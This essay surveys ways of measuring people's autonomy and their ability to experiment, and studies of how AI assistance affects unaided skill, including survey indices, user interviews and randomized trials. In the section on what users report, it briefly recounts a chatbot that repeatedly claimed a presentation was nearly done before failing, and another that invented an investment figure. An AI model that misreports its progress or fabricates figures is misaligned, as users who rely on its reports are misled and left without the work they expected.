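A survey could borrow the phrase and ask shopkeepers whether they tried anything new last year and whether they could have if they had wanted to. Of the three shopkeepers who tried nothing, the second question would separate the one who likes her shop as it is from the one who would have risked losing her lease. But the third, who didn't know a trial could be so small, would wrongly answer that she couldn't have. If an AI adviser then told her about small trials, her answer would change while her real opportunities stayed the same.

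Some interviewers ask people who will contribute most to changing their lives and offer a list of answers, including the respondent, family, community and the government. Researchers could now add an AI assistant to the list and count how many people choose it over themselves.

OPHI's questionnaire ends with a ten-step ladder, with people who have no power at the bottom and those most able to pursue goals they value at the top. Respondents say which step they are on today, which they will be on in five years, and which most of their neighbours are on. The comparison with neighbours matters because some goals are competitive. A shopkeeper who moves up one step while her rivals move up two may be better at running trials and still lose customers.

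### Scoring motives

A franchisee who runs five trials because head office ordered them and a shopkeeper who runs five of her own have done the same number of things for different reasons. The Relative Autonomy Index, which the psychologists Richard Ryan, Edward Deci and others developed, puts a number on that difference. Vaz, Pratley and Alkire (2015), in *Measuring Women's Autonomy in Chad Using the Relative Autonomy Index*, explain how it works. An interviewer picks one area of life, such as paid work, and reads out possible reasons for what the respondent does there. She rates each from 1 (strongly disagree) to 4 (strongly agree). Her average ratings for three kinds of reason give three scores:

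- E, external: she has no alternative, wants a reward or fears punishment.
- I, introjected: she wants to please people or avoid their blame.
- A, autonomous: she enjoys the activity or thinks it important.

The index is 3A − 2E − I, so it runs from −9 to 9. OPHI illustrates it with Miriam, who took a dull and dangerous factory job because of the salary and pressure from her family. Her ratings are E = 4, I = 3 and A = 1, so her score is 3 − 8 − 3 = −8.

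Respondents rate every reason instead of choosing one because most people have several. Another of OPHI's characters, Sonia, is a single mother who has to work but loves making dresses. She might give ratings of 3, 1 and 4, which come to +5. Of the two people with five trials each, the franchisee might give ratings of 4, 2 and 2, which come to −4, and the independent shopkeeper might give 2, 1 and 4, which come to +7.

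The weights add up to zero, so anyone who rates all the reasons the same scores 0. This helps protect against respondents who agree with everything to please the interviewer, but it also gives the same score to a person with strong but conflicting motives and a person with hardly any motive.

Researchers could also ask people why they use AI. In both studies in *When does working with AI empower or entrap university faculty?*, teachers who worked more with AI reported more willing enthusiasm for it, but also more pressured, compulsive enthusiasm. Researchers therefore can't tell from hours of use whether a teacher uses AI because it helps her explore or because she feels she must.

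*Measuring Autonomy* (Vaz, Alkire and colleagues, 2019) studied men and women in rural Bangladesh and concluded that neither age, education nor income is a suitable proxy for autonomy, which suggests that researchers can't use these facts in place of long interviews. It also judged the index broadly valid and reliable, although an earlier report on rural Bangladesh, *Measuring autonomy in Bangladesh* (Alkire, Vaz and colleagues, 2013), had found mixed evidence on whether the index measures the right concept.

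Hanmer and Klugman (2015), in *Exploring Women's Agency and Empowerment in Developing Countries*, seem to have found the opposite about education. In surveys from 58 countries, women who had completed secondary school consistently had more agency. But these surveys measure things like household decisions and domestic violence, not motives. A factor that matters on average can also be a poor guide to individuals. Suppose 70% of women with secondary schooling have a say in large purchases, compared with 50% of other women. Education then matters, but guessing whether each woman has a say from her schooling would be wrong for 30% of the first group and half of the second. Likewise, an AI company that knows its users' age, education and income still knows little about whether their trials are their own.

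### Goals, confidence and action

*Measuring Women's Agency*, a World Bank working paper (Donald, Koolwal and colleagues, 2017), divides agency into three parts: setting goals, believing that one can achieve them (the "sense of agency"), and acting on them. A National Academies presentation places the Relative Autonomy Index mainly under goal-setting, because a goal imposed by others may not reflect a person's own values.

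Surveys usually measure the sense of agency with two kinds of question. Questions about locus of control concern whether outcomes depend on what people do or on luck and powerful others. Questions about self-efficacy concern whether the respondent could do what is needed. The World Bank's *Measuring Women's Sense of Control and Efficacy* explains that one can't replace the other because someone may think that effort brings results but doubt that she can make the effort. For example, a shopkeeper might be sure that careful trials make shops more profitable, but also sure that she would run one badly.

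An AI adviser makes the self-efficacy question ambiguous. A shopkeeper who has had the adviser for a year will probably assume she can use it when a survey asks whether she could plan a fair trial. Her confidence may have risen from 4 to 8 out of 10 without any change in what she thinks she could do alone. A survey therefore has to ask separately what people think they could do with the adviser and what they think they could do without it.

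The questions also have to work in more than one country. Clingain, Donald and Hernandez-de-Benito (2025), in *Measuring Agency Through Psychological Constructs in Lower-Income Settings*, developed four scales for poorer countries: one for goal-setting, one for locus of control, and two for self-efficacy (one in farming, one in earning a living generally). The World Bank's *Measuring agency in lower-income settings* reports 38,000 respondents and warns that scales from rich Western countries may measure the wrong thing elsewhere. AI companies would face the same problem if they translated one English questionnaire for users around the world.

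### An index of the ability to experiment

Researchers often want a single figure to summarize each person's many answers. The International Food Policy Research Institute (IFPRI) explains how to calculate one in its definitions for the project-level Women's Empowerment in Agriculture Index, which agricultural projects use to check whether they have helped women. (Empowerment here is unrelated to the measure in bits.) The index has ten indicators, including self-efficacy, a say in decisions about earning a living, ownership of land or other assets, control over income, a manageable workload and membership of a group. The calculation has six steps.

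1. Set a cutoff for each indicator, so that every woman either passes or fails it.
2. Give each indicator a weight of one tenth. A woman's disempowerment score is the share she fails, so four failures make 0.4.
3. Count her as empowered if she passes at least 80% of the indicators, that is, eight of the ten.
4. Find the headcount H, the share of women who are disempowered.
5. Find the intensity A, the average disempowerment score among those women only.
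6. Multiply the two. The disempowerment index is H × A.

The multiplication is there because the headcount alone would miss some progress. If a project helps a woman who failed eight indicators to pass four of them, she is still disempowered, so H stays the same, but A falls. (The full index also gives a weight of 10% to equality between the man and woman in each household, which the adaptation below leaves out.)

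This illustrative table adapts the method to experimentation, but nobody has validated its indicators or cutoffs. The first six indicators concern opportunity, so the shopkeeper answers them assuming she has her usual help. The last four concern what she can do alone.

| Indicator | She passes if she... | What an AI adviser could change |
|---|---|---|
| Spare time | has three free hours a week | Free up time by doing routine work |
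| Savings to absorb a failure | could lose the cost of a small trial and still pay the rent | Make the trial cheaper |
| Permission to try | needs nobody's consent, or could get it | Help her ask, or help head office take over all testing |
| Materials | can get what the trial requires | Find suppliers |
| Options | can list three quite different things to try | Add ideas, or add twenty near-copies |
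| Company | knows someone who would join in or comment frankly | Help her find a partner, or replace the friend she used to ask |
| Choosing a question | can explain what she wants to learn and why | Help her think, or think for her |
| Setting up a test | can plan a fair comparison | Teach her, or do it for her |
| Skill in reading results | can judge whether a sample trial worked | Teach her, or do it for her |
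| Changing course | can revise a plan when a sample trial goes badly | Steady her nerve, or talk her into carrying on |

Suppose ten shopkeepers answer the survey before they get an AI adviser. Four pass everything, and the other six each fall short on spare time, savings, options and setting up a test. The headcount is 0.6 and the intensity is 0.4, so the index is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24.

A year later, all ten people use the adviser, have stopped reading their own results and can no longer do so alone. Of the six who used to fail four indicators, three now have the time, savings and options they lacked. They fail only on setting up a test and reading results, so they count as empowered. The other three have gained only options and can no longer read results alone, so they still fail four. The headcount is now 0.3 and the intensity is still 0.4, which gives an index of 0.12.

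Measured disempowerment has halved, even though nobody in the group can now tell whether a trial worked. The index omits most of this loss because it doesn't count the failures of anyone who passes at least eight indicators. IFPRI calls this censoring and uses it to focus on the people who are worst off, which makes sense for an aid project. Researchers tracking AI's effects should also publish the uncensored failure rate for each indicator, which IFPRI defines too. In the example, the number of people who fail on savings falls from six to three, while the number who fail on reading results rises from zero to ten.

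The 80% rule also lets strength in one area make up for weakness in another, but the conditions for an experiment often can't substitute for each other. A shopkeeper who lacks both savings and permission may pass the other eight indicators and count as empowered, yet she can't start an experiment. An adapted index should probably make a few indicators compulsory. An index built on pass marks can also miss gradual change. If the pass mark for reading results is 60, a fall from 90 to 62 leaves the index unchanged.

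### What AI users report

Interviews can bring up effects that nobody thought to put in a questionnaire. Beacock, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency*, studied 51 daily chatbot users (18 in New York, 19 in Singapore and 14 in Berlin). Between April and July 2025, users recorded short videos about three experiences with AI. Researchers then interviewed them at home or at work for about two hours, and often went through recent conversations with them. In each country, they also interviewed four users together with a friend or relative, to see whether the two accounts matched, and later spoke to four users again.

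The commonest report was of greater agency. The researchers sorted these perceived gains into five dimensions, here with examples from users whose names they changed:

- instrumental (getting tasks done): Liam photographed a broken door, learned what the part was called and fixed it.
- cognitive (thinking clearly and forming opinions): Lazar discusses philosophy with AI to put his thoughts in order.
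- affective (understanding and managing feelings): Angela uses it to calm down enough to judge a situation.
- relational (dealing with other people): Teddy has it guess people's personalities from their LinkedIn profiles before an interview.
- structural (finding one's way through institutions and shaping them): Koh, whose son has autism, learned enough to judge whether clinicians knew their job.

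Some of the changes that users linked to AI were experiments in Mill's sense. Lotte, a flight attendant in her forties, said AI had got her past a gap in her skills so that she could make music and become a DJ. A business register would not have recorded this as an experiment, and a log of her conversations might not show that she ever performed.

Users reported fewer structural gains than other kinds of gains. They generally didn't feel that AI gave them any influence over the labour market, government or the technology itself, and Elsa, an actor and care worker in Berlin, felt powerless about its effects on society. Boudreaux's model of collective decisions allows for this pattern, in which people can do more individually while their say in common affairs shrinks. But a feeling of powerlessness doesn't show that anyone lost influence, since few people had much influence over the labour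 market before chatbots.

Mistakes hardly put these users off. Rhonda, who runs a small business, asked a chatbot for a presentation to investors. It repeatedly replied that the work was nearly done, then failed ten hours before the meeting, and she had to make the slides herself. She kept using it because she credited it with taking her from 60% of her potential to over 80% and with helping her leave a religious cult. A chatbot gave Sal, a medical student, investment advice that included an invented figure, which he noticed only after a long exchange. He laughed it off, saying he had never trusted the chatbot.

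Beacock and colleagues conclude that perceived agency, more than reliability, keeps people using AI. The interviews can't quite establish this, because the researchers recruited people who still used a chatbot every day, so anyone who had quit after a bad mistake wouldn't have been in the study. Tolerating errors can also be sensible. Teddy accepts a small chance of error when the consequences would be minor. That rule suits brainstorming but not deciding whether a trial worked, and it helps only if he can tell which errors would be serious.

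Users with unstable lives and little support tended to use AI for more sensitive matters and reported the largest gains. Angela, who worked several jobs and had recently lost a parent, said it had helped her reverse her prediabetes, leave her partner and get an abusive manager fired. She also said that her best friend "used to be my ChatGPT". AI may help people most when they have nobody else to ask. These reports may also overstate its benefits, because people who start using something at a low point often feel better a year later anyway, and those with few friends have fewer people to tell them that the advice is bad.

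Confidence also mattered. Lila, who had long doubted herself, kept revising work emails with ChatGPT and then blamed herself for the wasted time, since she assumed its version must be better than hers. When a chatbot got stuck on a problem, Teddy simply switched to another. Isaac, a young man in Singapore who had always felt in control of his life, reported no gain in agency. Some people who felt more capable worried about the long run. Travis caught himself reaching for a chatbot to do a simple sum and feared he was "getting dumb".

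These interviews are good evidence of how frequent users understand their own lives, but not of how common such experiences are. Nobody knows what would have happened to Rhonda or Angela without AI. Google, which sells one of the chatbots that participants used, funded the study through Jigsaw, the unit where several of the researchers work.

### When feelings move in opposite directions

An experiment can show more about causes, because researchers decide who uses AI and how. *Passive AI use at work increases feelings of work meaninglessness, study finds* (Tkacik, 2026) describes an experiment by Yidan Yin, a management researcher at Penn State, and three colleagues, published in *Scientific Reports*. They recruited about 270 professionals in human resources, communications and management for two writing tasks like those in their jobs. In the first task, one group wrote without AI, another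 worked out their own ideas with AI, and a third copied and pasted the AI's answers. Everyone did the second task without AI.

After the first task, people who had pasted AI output felt nearly 20% less ownership of the result than those who had written alone. Their work felt nearly 10% less meaningful, and their self-efficacy (confidence in doing such a task without AI) was also nearly 10% lower. But they enjoyed the task more and were more satisfied with the outcome, by up to 29%. People who had worked with AI rated their ownership, meaning and self-efficacy about the same as people who had written alone.

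After the second task, people who had pasted AI text in the first still had less confidence and found the work less meaningful. Their satisfaction with their writing was 21% lower than that of people who had written by hand both times. Working together with AI in the first task protected people from this drop.

Whether AI helped the pasters depends on what they are asked, even a minute after they finished. A company that collects only satisfaction scores would see a clear benefit and miss the harm it would have found by asking whether they could do the task alone.

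The experiment took 20 to 30 minutes, so it showed effects lasting minutes, not months. The pasters' own text may just have looked clumsy next to the polished text they had pasted, so their lower satisfaction doesn't show that they wrote worse. People who paste because a researcher tells them to may also feel differently from people who choose to.

Other work supports the distinction between pasting and collaborating. Experiments cited in *The convergence paradox* found that people feel less ownership of text they produced with AI, even when they claim to be its authors, and that the feeling returns as they contribute more to it themselves. In *From AI dependence to reflective collaboration*, students still felt that AI-assisted work was theirs if they had set the goals, judged and revised the output, and could explain the result. Those are close to the steps of an experiment that a shopkeeper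 would have to do herself.

International polls could test how widespread such feelings are. The World Values Survey has people rate their freedom of choice and control over their lives from 1 to 10, and Gallup's World Poll includes a question on whether they are satisfied with their freedom to choose what they do with their lives. Adding a question about AI use would be cheap. But people with more money or more control over their time may be quicker to take up AI, in which case a simple comparison of users with non-users would exaggerate its benefits. A better survey would follow the same people from before they start using AI until after, alongside others who haven't started. Even then, a question about life as a whole may be too broad to detect a change in how someone runs trials.

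### Adaptive preferences and incompatible concepts

People often adjust their wishes to what they can get. Economists and philosophers call the results adaptive preferences. These are a serious problem for any survey that measures freedom by how content people are with their choices, because anyone could count as free by lowering their aspirations far enough. *Organising Concepts of 'Women's Empowerment' for Measurement* (Gram, Morrison and Skordis-Worrall, 2018) cites Isaiah Berlin's comparison with the fox in Aesop's fable, who can't reach the grapes and decides that they are sour.

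An AI adviser could produce sour grapes without forbidding anything. A shopkeeper who no longer knows how to read her own sales figures may decide that they are tedious and that she never wanted to read them. She would score well on the Relative Autonomy Index because she does what she wants. Surveys can also understate agency, because more opportunities can raise people's aspirations. A shopkeeper who learns from her adviser how much she could try may feel more frustrated, even though she can do more.

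Gram and colleagues describe a woman with medical training who gives up her career because her husband forbids her to work, but who is content because she sincerely wants to please him. She would score at the bottom on a measure of her options and near the top on a measure of her satisfaction, so averaging the two would make her half empowered. Gram and colleagues argue that this result makes no sense for anyone who thinks people need the chance to conduct experiments in living, because she never got to find out what life as a doctor was like.

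They list several such choices that researchers have to make. Does empowerment belong to individuals or groups? Are the barriers in people's minds or in their surroundings? Should researchers measure the options people have for the future, or their motives for what they've already done? Do people's own goals count, or goals that experts chose for them?

Another of these choices is whether a person has to act for herself to count as having agency, or whether it is enough that others bring about what she wants. Gram and his co-authors weren't writing about AI, but this choice closely resembles the dispute over AI and skill. They cite a critic of the second view, who argued that relying on others deprives people of the chance to develop self-reliance and skill in making decisions. Its defenders reply that nobody in a modern society is fully self-reliant, and that demanding self-reliance burdens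 people who need support. If the helper is an AI adviser rather than a husband or neighbour, the critic's argument is close to the case for measuring unaided ability, and the defenders' reply is close to the case for measuring assisted ability. If a shopkeeper scores 70 with her adviser and 40 without, the average of 55 measures neither ability.

Gram and colleagues therefore recommend choosing one concept as the main measure and using the others to check how much the result depends on that choice. This seems right for assisted and unaided ability, but it isn't an argument against every index. Savings, spare time and permission are all conditions for the ability to experiment, not rival definitions of it, so a researcher can sensibly combine them as long as she also publishes each one separately.

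### Felt gains and real ones

Beacock and colleagues warn that some of the gains in their interviews may be illusory, or may be greater confidence without new skills or material benefits. Sheilagh, an early-career musician, said that her chatbot reminded her of her good qualities, and she suspected that this kind of reassurance was why AI felt so powerful. A chatbot can offer such reassurance regardless of a musician's skill.

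Still, confidence can help people experiment. People who think they can do something are more likely to try it, and a first attempt is often the hardest part of an experiment. If reassurance from a chatbot gets Sheilagh to perform in public, she will learn how audiences respond, whether or not the reassurance was warranted. The risk comes later, when someone who feels sure of herself may not notice that a trial is failing.

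Some reported gains are easy to check. Charmaine, who works in Singapore, credited AI with faster career growth and higher pay. A researcher could check her payslips, although these wouldn't show that AI was the cause. A doctor could test whether Angela's prediabetes is gone. But nobody can check whether Rhonda has gone from 60% of her potential to 80%. Ratings of single conversations have a similar weakness, because users may rate a pleasant and convincing answer highly and learn a month later that it was wrong.

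Surveys can partly correct for shifting standards by using vignettes, short descriptions of fictional people. Donald and colleagues tested vignettes as a way to measure goal-setting in sub-Saharan Africa. A survey of AI users could describe a shopkeeper who stocks whatever her adviser recommends, and ask respondents to place both her and themselves on the ladder of power. Suppose a respondent puts herself on step 6 and the shopkeeper on step 4, and a year later puts herself on step 7 and the same shopkeeper on step 6. The shopkeeper hasn't changed, so the respondent's standard must have dropped by about two steps. By her old standard, she would now be on step 5, a step lower than a year ago, even though she reported moving up.

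Researchers can compare how well people expect to perform a skill with how well they actually do. For example, a shopkeeper could predict her score before taking a test without her adviser. If she predicts 65 and gets 40, she has overestimated herself by 25 points, and she probably won't prepare for the day when the adviser is unavailable or wrong. The people who pasted AI's answers in Yin's experiment may have made the opposite mistake, because their confidence fell after a few minutes and they could hardly have forgotten how to write in that time. A shopkeeper like them might predict 35 and score 50, and then pass up trials she could run well by herself.

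## Experiments that take the assistant away

People may overestimate or underestimate how well they would do without AI, so researchers can remove the AI and test them instead. Such a trial usually has four steps.

1. Decide at random who gets AI and who doesn't.
2. Let both groups work on the same tasks for a while.
3. Remove the AI.
4. Give everyone the same test, without help.

The AI group's average test score measures U1, its unaided ability after using AI. Because people were assigned to groups at random, the control group's average estimates what U1 would have been without AI. The difference between the two averages is therefore an estimate of AI's effect on U1.

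A gap between the two groups can appear even if both improved, one more slowly than the other. To tell slower improvement from decline, researchers also need to test both groups before anyone gets AI.

### Fractions and reading

Grace Liu of Carnegie Mellon University and four colleagues recruited 1,222 people online for three such trials, which they report in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*. In the first, 354 people worked through 15 fraction problems of increasing difficulty. About half had a chatbot next to the first 12 problems. The researchers had given it the solutions, so people could type "answer?" and copy the reply. Everyone did the last three problems without it. Participants could skip any problem.

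The AI group solved 57% of the last three problems and skipped 20%. The control group solved 74% and skipped 11%.

These figures may greatly exaggerate the effect. The researchers tried to remove people who couldn't do fractions by dropping anyone who solved fewer than 3 of the first 12 problems, but people in the AI group who couldn't do fractions could pass with the chatbot's help. This check and an attention test together removed 43 of the 163 people in the control group and only 6 of the 191 in the AI group.

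If the AI group had lost the same share of its members as the control group, another 44 people would have dropped out. If those 44 were all people who solved none of the last three problems, the remaining 141 would have averaged 75%, and the gap would have disappeared. This is the extreme case, but it is possible, because the published average and spread imply that between a fifth and a third of the AI group solved none of those problems. The first trial therefore can't establish by itself that AI did any harm.

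Grace Liu and her colleagues fixed this problem in a second trial with 667 people. This time everyone did three easy problems before anyone got AI, and the researchers used only those problems and an attention test to decide whom to drop. They lost 41 people from each group. The control group also had a panel of worked examples that disappeared before the test, so that both groups saw their screens change. The AI group solved 71% of the test problems and the control group 77%. The AI group skipped 10% and the control group 7%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

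The third trial used reading questions like those in American college admission tests. The 201 participants read pairs of short texts, for example about whether video gaming is a sport, and chose how the author of one would reply to the other. After answering five questions with or without AI, everyone answered three more without it. The AI group got 76% right and skipped 8%, while the control group got 89% right and skipped 1%.

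The second trial deserves the most weight because it was the largest and equal numbers of people dropped out of both groups. It found a fairly small loss, some of which may just come from missed practice. The first test problem, (2/3 + 1/4) × 3/5, had come up earlier in the session. People in the control group had worked it out by hand, or had got it wrong and then seen the right answer. Many people in the AI group had only copied the answer from the chatbot. They may have learned less than the control group without losing any skill they had before.

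### Giving up

The skip rates matter because most experiments need more than one attempt. If each version of a shopkeeper's trial has a 20% chance of working and she is willing to try five versions, she has a 67% chance of finding one that works. If she gives up after three, her chance is 49%.

Grace Liu and her colleagues suggest two reasons why AI might make people give up sooner. After a run of instant answers, working alone may feel slower and harder than it used to. People who never struggle with a problem may also never find out what they can do. The trials didn't test either explanation.

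It isn't clear how far these skip rates apply outside the trials. The researchers told participants that their pay didn't depend on getting answers right. They consider this a strength, since someone who skips a problem when a wrong guess wouldn't reduce their pay has clearly decided not to try. But participants had nothing at stake, so they had less reason to keep going than a shopkeeper with £1,000 of plants on the shelf. Some may also have skipped problems simply because they were annoyed that the chatbot had gone.

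An experimenter also needs to know when to stop. Every fraction problem has an answer, but a houseplant trial may have no version that works, and then the shopkeeper who gives up earliest does best. A skip rate measures people's willingness to make an effort but doesn't measure how well they judge whether it is worthwhile.

### Answers or hints

In the second fraction trial, the 61% of the AI group who said they had mainly used the chatbot to get answers solved 65% of the test problems. The 27% who said they had used it for hints or clarification solved 76%, and the 12% who said they hadn't used it solved 89%. The control group solved 77%, about the same as the hint group, but this doesn't establish that hints do no harm.

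However, people chose how to use the chatbot. The 12% who ignored it beat the control group by 12 points. Neither group had used AI, so the people who ignored the chatbot were probably more able or more determined from the start, even though the three easy problems hadn't shown a significant difference. Likewise, the people who asked for answers may have been less able or less determined.

Researchers can avoid this problem by also deciding at random who gets hints. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) did this with nearly 1,000 high school pupils in Turkey in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*. One group practised maths with an ordinary chatbot, another with a tutoring version that gave hints instead of answers, and a third with only textbooks and other traditional resources, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *Without Guardrails, Generative AI Can Harm Education*.

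*Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, a summary of the same trial, reports that pupils with the ordinary chatbot did 48% better than the control group during practice, and those with the tutor did 127% better. On an exam without AI, the pupils who had used the ordinary chatbot did 17% worse than the control group, while those who had used the tutor did about as well as the control group. Practice scores alone would therefore have overstated how much either chatbot helped pupils learn.

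The tutor also included material from teachers, so the hints may not explain all of its benefit. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) lists six experiments, including this one, that randomly steered learners towards different ways of using the same AI. In four of them, steering people away from simply collecting answers raised their later unaided scores, with effect sizes between 0.13 and 0.78. An effect size (d) is the difference between two group averages divided by the spread of individual scores. For example, the 6-point gap in the second fraction trial is an effect size of 0.2. In the other two, steering made no clear difference. One of these only gave people written advice on using ChatGPT, which led them to paste in fewer questions but didn't improve their exam scores.

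### Programmers and doctors

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) studied learning on the job by giving 52 programmers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with an unfamiliar code library. Half had an AI assistant that could write the entire solution if asked. Everyone then took a quiz on the library without AI. The AI group scored about 4 points lower out of 27, an effect size of 0.74, and had not finished the tasks significantly faster.

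The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code. People without AI had run into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them on their own. Anthropic, the AI company where the two researchers did this work, points out in its summary of the trial that people will still need such skills to catch AI's mistakes.

Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of the sessions and sorted the AI users into six groups by how they used it. The groups that had the AI write or repair their code averaged between 24% and 39% on the quiz, while those that asked for explanations, or asked only about concepts, averaged between 65% and 86%. Each group had only two to seven people, and they chose their own approach, so the figures are hardly evidence of cause and effect. Still, it is encouraging that the seven who asked only about concepts averaged 65% and took about 22 minutes, not much longer than the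 four who had the AI do everything and averaged 39%.

With 26 people in each group, the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 1.3. Even so, *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) reports a similar pattern with coding agents, AI systems that do programming work with less supervision. The agents made programmers more productive but harmed their understanding.

In any online trial, people assigned to work without AI may use it anyway. On the first recruitment website Shen and Tamkin tried, 35% of the group without AI did so, and about 25% still did after a stricter warning. They switched to another website and checked screen recordings. Grace Liu and her colleagues asked people not to use other AI. If some used it anyway during the test, the measured gap between the groups could be too large or too small, depending on which group cheated more.

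The pupils and programmers were learning something new, so their lower scores mostly reflect skills they didn't acquire. The doctors in the colonoscopy study by Budzyń and colleagues, however, already had the skill. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medicine, the study compared 795 unaided procedures in the three months before four Polish centres introduced AI with 648 in the three months after. Detection fell by 6 points, though the true fall could plausibly be anywhere from 1.6 to 10.5 points.

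Unlike the other trials, this study involved experienced people, months of ordinary use and serious consequences for patients. But the centres didn't assign AI at random, and the study had no comparison group without AI over the same months. A change in the season or differences between the patients could therefore explain the fall. The study is weak evidence that experienced professionals lose their skills, but it is a good reason to run a randomized trial with them.

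### Trials that found no loss, or a gain

In Contractor and Reyes's experiment, AI helped people learn. They gave 211 students at an American college up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. About half could use AI. On a test without AI straight afterwards, those with access to AI scored 7 percentage points higher than the others, who averaged 56%.

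A week later, the AI group was still about 4 points ahead, and graders rated their new, unaided essays slightly higher. Both differences narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance. Students could win money for good scores, and supervisors watched them work. Still, more students in the AI group broke the rules during the first test. When Contractor and Reyes left out everyone who admitted to it, the initial effect fell from 0.28 to 0.15. They found no cheating a week later.

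They also combined 14 earlier trials that tested students without AI. On average, access to AI raised unaided scores by 0.19, and the true average is probably between 0.08 and 0.29. Some of these trials lasted weeks. In Sierra Leone, teachers used a guided version of Google's Gemini in half of their maths lessons for eight weeks, and their pupils scored 0.26 higher than those in other classes. In Nigeria, pupils who had practised English with a chatbot scored 0.21 higher on an ordinary school exam, although teachers guided those sessions, which may explain some of the gain. In other trials, programming students in Munich and students learning Esperanto in Nottingham knew about as much after using ChatGPT as after working without it.

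| Trial | Task | Effect on unaided score (d) |
|---|---|---|
| Grace Liu and colleagues, first trial | Fractions | −0.45 |
| Second trial | Fractions | −0.20 |
| Third trial | Reading | −0.42 |
| Bastani and colleagues, ordinary chatbot | School maths | −0.19 |
| Same trial, tutor with hints | School maths | −0.01 |
| Shen and Tamkin | New code library | −0.74 |
| Contractor and Reyes, same day | New topic | +0.28 |
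| Same trial, one week later | New topic | +0.21 |
| Average of 14 earlier student trials | Various | +0.19 |

The average of 14 trials is probably a little too high. Every effect of 0.4 or more comes from a trial with fewer than 200 people, and small trials give more erratic results. In the trials with more than 200 people, effects range from −0.19 to 0.34. The average also excludes working adults, so it leaves out the trials by Liu and by Shen and Tamkin. But it includes the pupils in Turkey, and it shows that their loss wasn't typical of students.

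Other recent trials found little or no difference once the AI was taken away. *Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?* (2026) describes a course on mathematical proofs in which students with earlier access to AI got better homework marks but did about as well as the others on the next exam. In a board game experiment, *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026), AI improved people's play while they had it, but there was no reliable gain or loss afterwards. People who did better with the AI tended to do worse without it. Those who often thought aloud while talking to the AI later played better than the control group, but they had chosen to think aloud, so it may not have been the cause.

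Evidence from work is mixed too. In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026), people did an office task with or without AI. They then explained the cause of the problem as if their boss had asked, and could earn money for good answers. Contractor and Reyes report that people with less education kept some of their gains in this test. They also cite a trial in which senior patent lawyers wrote better on their own after using an AI drafting assistant, while junior ones didn't. Perhaps people need to know a field already to learn from watching AI work in it. If so, the adviser might teach an experienced shopkeeper something a beginner would miss.

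### Time and delay

The results likely differ in part because AI affects how long people work. Contractor and Reyes gave everyone the same 35 minutes, and both groups used nearly all of it. Students with AI spent less of that time writing and more reading and searching. In ordinary life they could have stopped early. Contractor and Reyes cite a study of Chinese secondary pupils in which the harm from AI was concentrated among those who finished their homework fastest. Pupils who used AI did equally well in exams if they took as long as everyone else.

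*Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) found a similar pattern in millions of interactions on a commercial maths platform. After ChatGPT appeared, students spent less time on problems and learned less from them. The study compared problems that AI can easily solve with problems it can't, and supervised work with unsupervised work, rather than assigning AI at random. An adviser that saves the shopkeeper an hour of planning might make her a better planner if she uses the hour to check its plan, but not if she goes home early.

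Most of these trials also tested people within minutes. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes one exception, a 2025 trial by Barcaui. Students who had studied with ChatGPT scored 11 points lower than the others on a surprise test 45 days later. Together with Contractor and Reyes's result after a week, this suggests that both harm and benefit can outlast the session. Neither result shows what happens after years of use.

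Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, tested people before, during and after they had AI, to distinguish a decline from slower learning. They asked 124 adults to put six objects in order from a list of clues, with bonuses for correct answers. For 20 minutes, some could click for help. Each click revealed one object's position and deducted a fraction of a point.

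All the groups improved. Between the first test and the last, people without help gained 1.95 correctly placed objects per minute, while those with the cheapest help gained 1.32, a difference that might be due to chance. On the last test, the groups were equally accurate, but people who had had cheap help took 112 seconds per puzzle, compared with 92 for those without help. Shopkeepers who used AI could likewise be right that they had improved, even if a critic were also right that AI had held them back.

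AI can leave people worse at a set task than they would have been without it, most clearly when it gives them answers and they stop practising. This loss is not inevitable, and it is usually smaller when the AI gives hints or explanations.

### A trial that would measure experimenting

In nearly all of these trials, researchers chose the question and graded the answer, so participants didn't decide what was worth finding out or how to test it. Failing also had little or no consequence for them. Someone could score 100% on a fractions test and still be very bad at working out whether plants sell.

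The same design could measure experimentation itself if the task were to discover how an unknown system works. Wu and colleagues' puzzles involved a little of this kind of discovery, because some objects carried markers that revealed where they belonged, and participants could learn to use them. But participants didn't choose which puzzles to try. A better version would let them choose every trial.

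Suppose each participant runs a simulated greenhouse with three switches, for extra light, daily watering and fertiliser. Each week she sets the switches and sees how many trays of plants she gets. The hidden rule is that she gets 10 trays, or 16 if watering and fertiliser are both on. If she starts with everything off and tries one switch at a time, she gets 10 trays every week and may conclude that nothing works. If she starts with everything on, she gets 16 trays but doesn't know why. She could then turn off a different switch each week, leaving the other two on. She would still get 16 trays without the light, but only 10 without the watering or the fertiliser. After these four weeks, she would know which two switches matter.

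Researchers could score her choice of trials separately from her luck. Suppose four possible rules still fit everything she has seen, and all are equally likely. If two of them predict 10 trays for her next trial and the other two predict 16, the result will rule out half of them, which is worth 1 bit of information. If all four predict 16, the trial will teach her nothing. Scores for the other steps could look like this:

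| Step | What the participant does | What researchers score |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the question | Picks one of three greenhouses to study | How much she could gain by understanding it |
| Thinking of options | Writes down possible rules before starting | How many clearly different rules she lists |
| Setting up a test | Sets the switches each week | Bits of information per trial |
| Affording failure | Pays for each trial from a small budget | Whether her money lasts until she finds the rule |
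| Reading the result | Explains what each crop shows, including in sunny weeks when all greenhouses do better | How often she is right |
| Changing course | Gets a misleading result early on | How many trials she needs to drop the wrong idea |

A few greenhouses should have no rule to find. The best participants would quickly abandon these and persist in the others, so the researchers could tell good reasons for giving up from bad ones, which they can't do from a skip rate. They could also randomize the budget to learn whether AI helps people with little money to spare more than it helps others.

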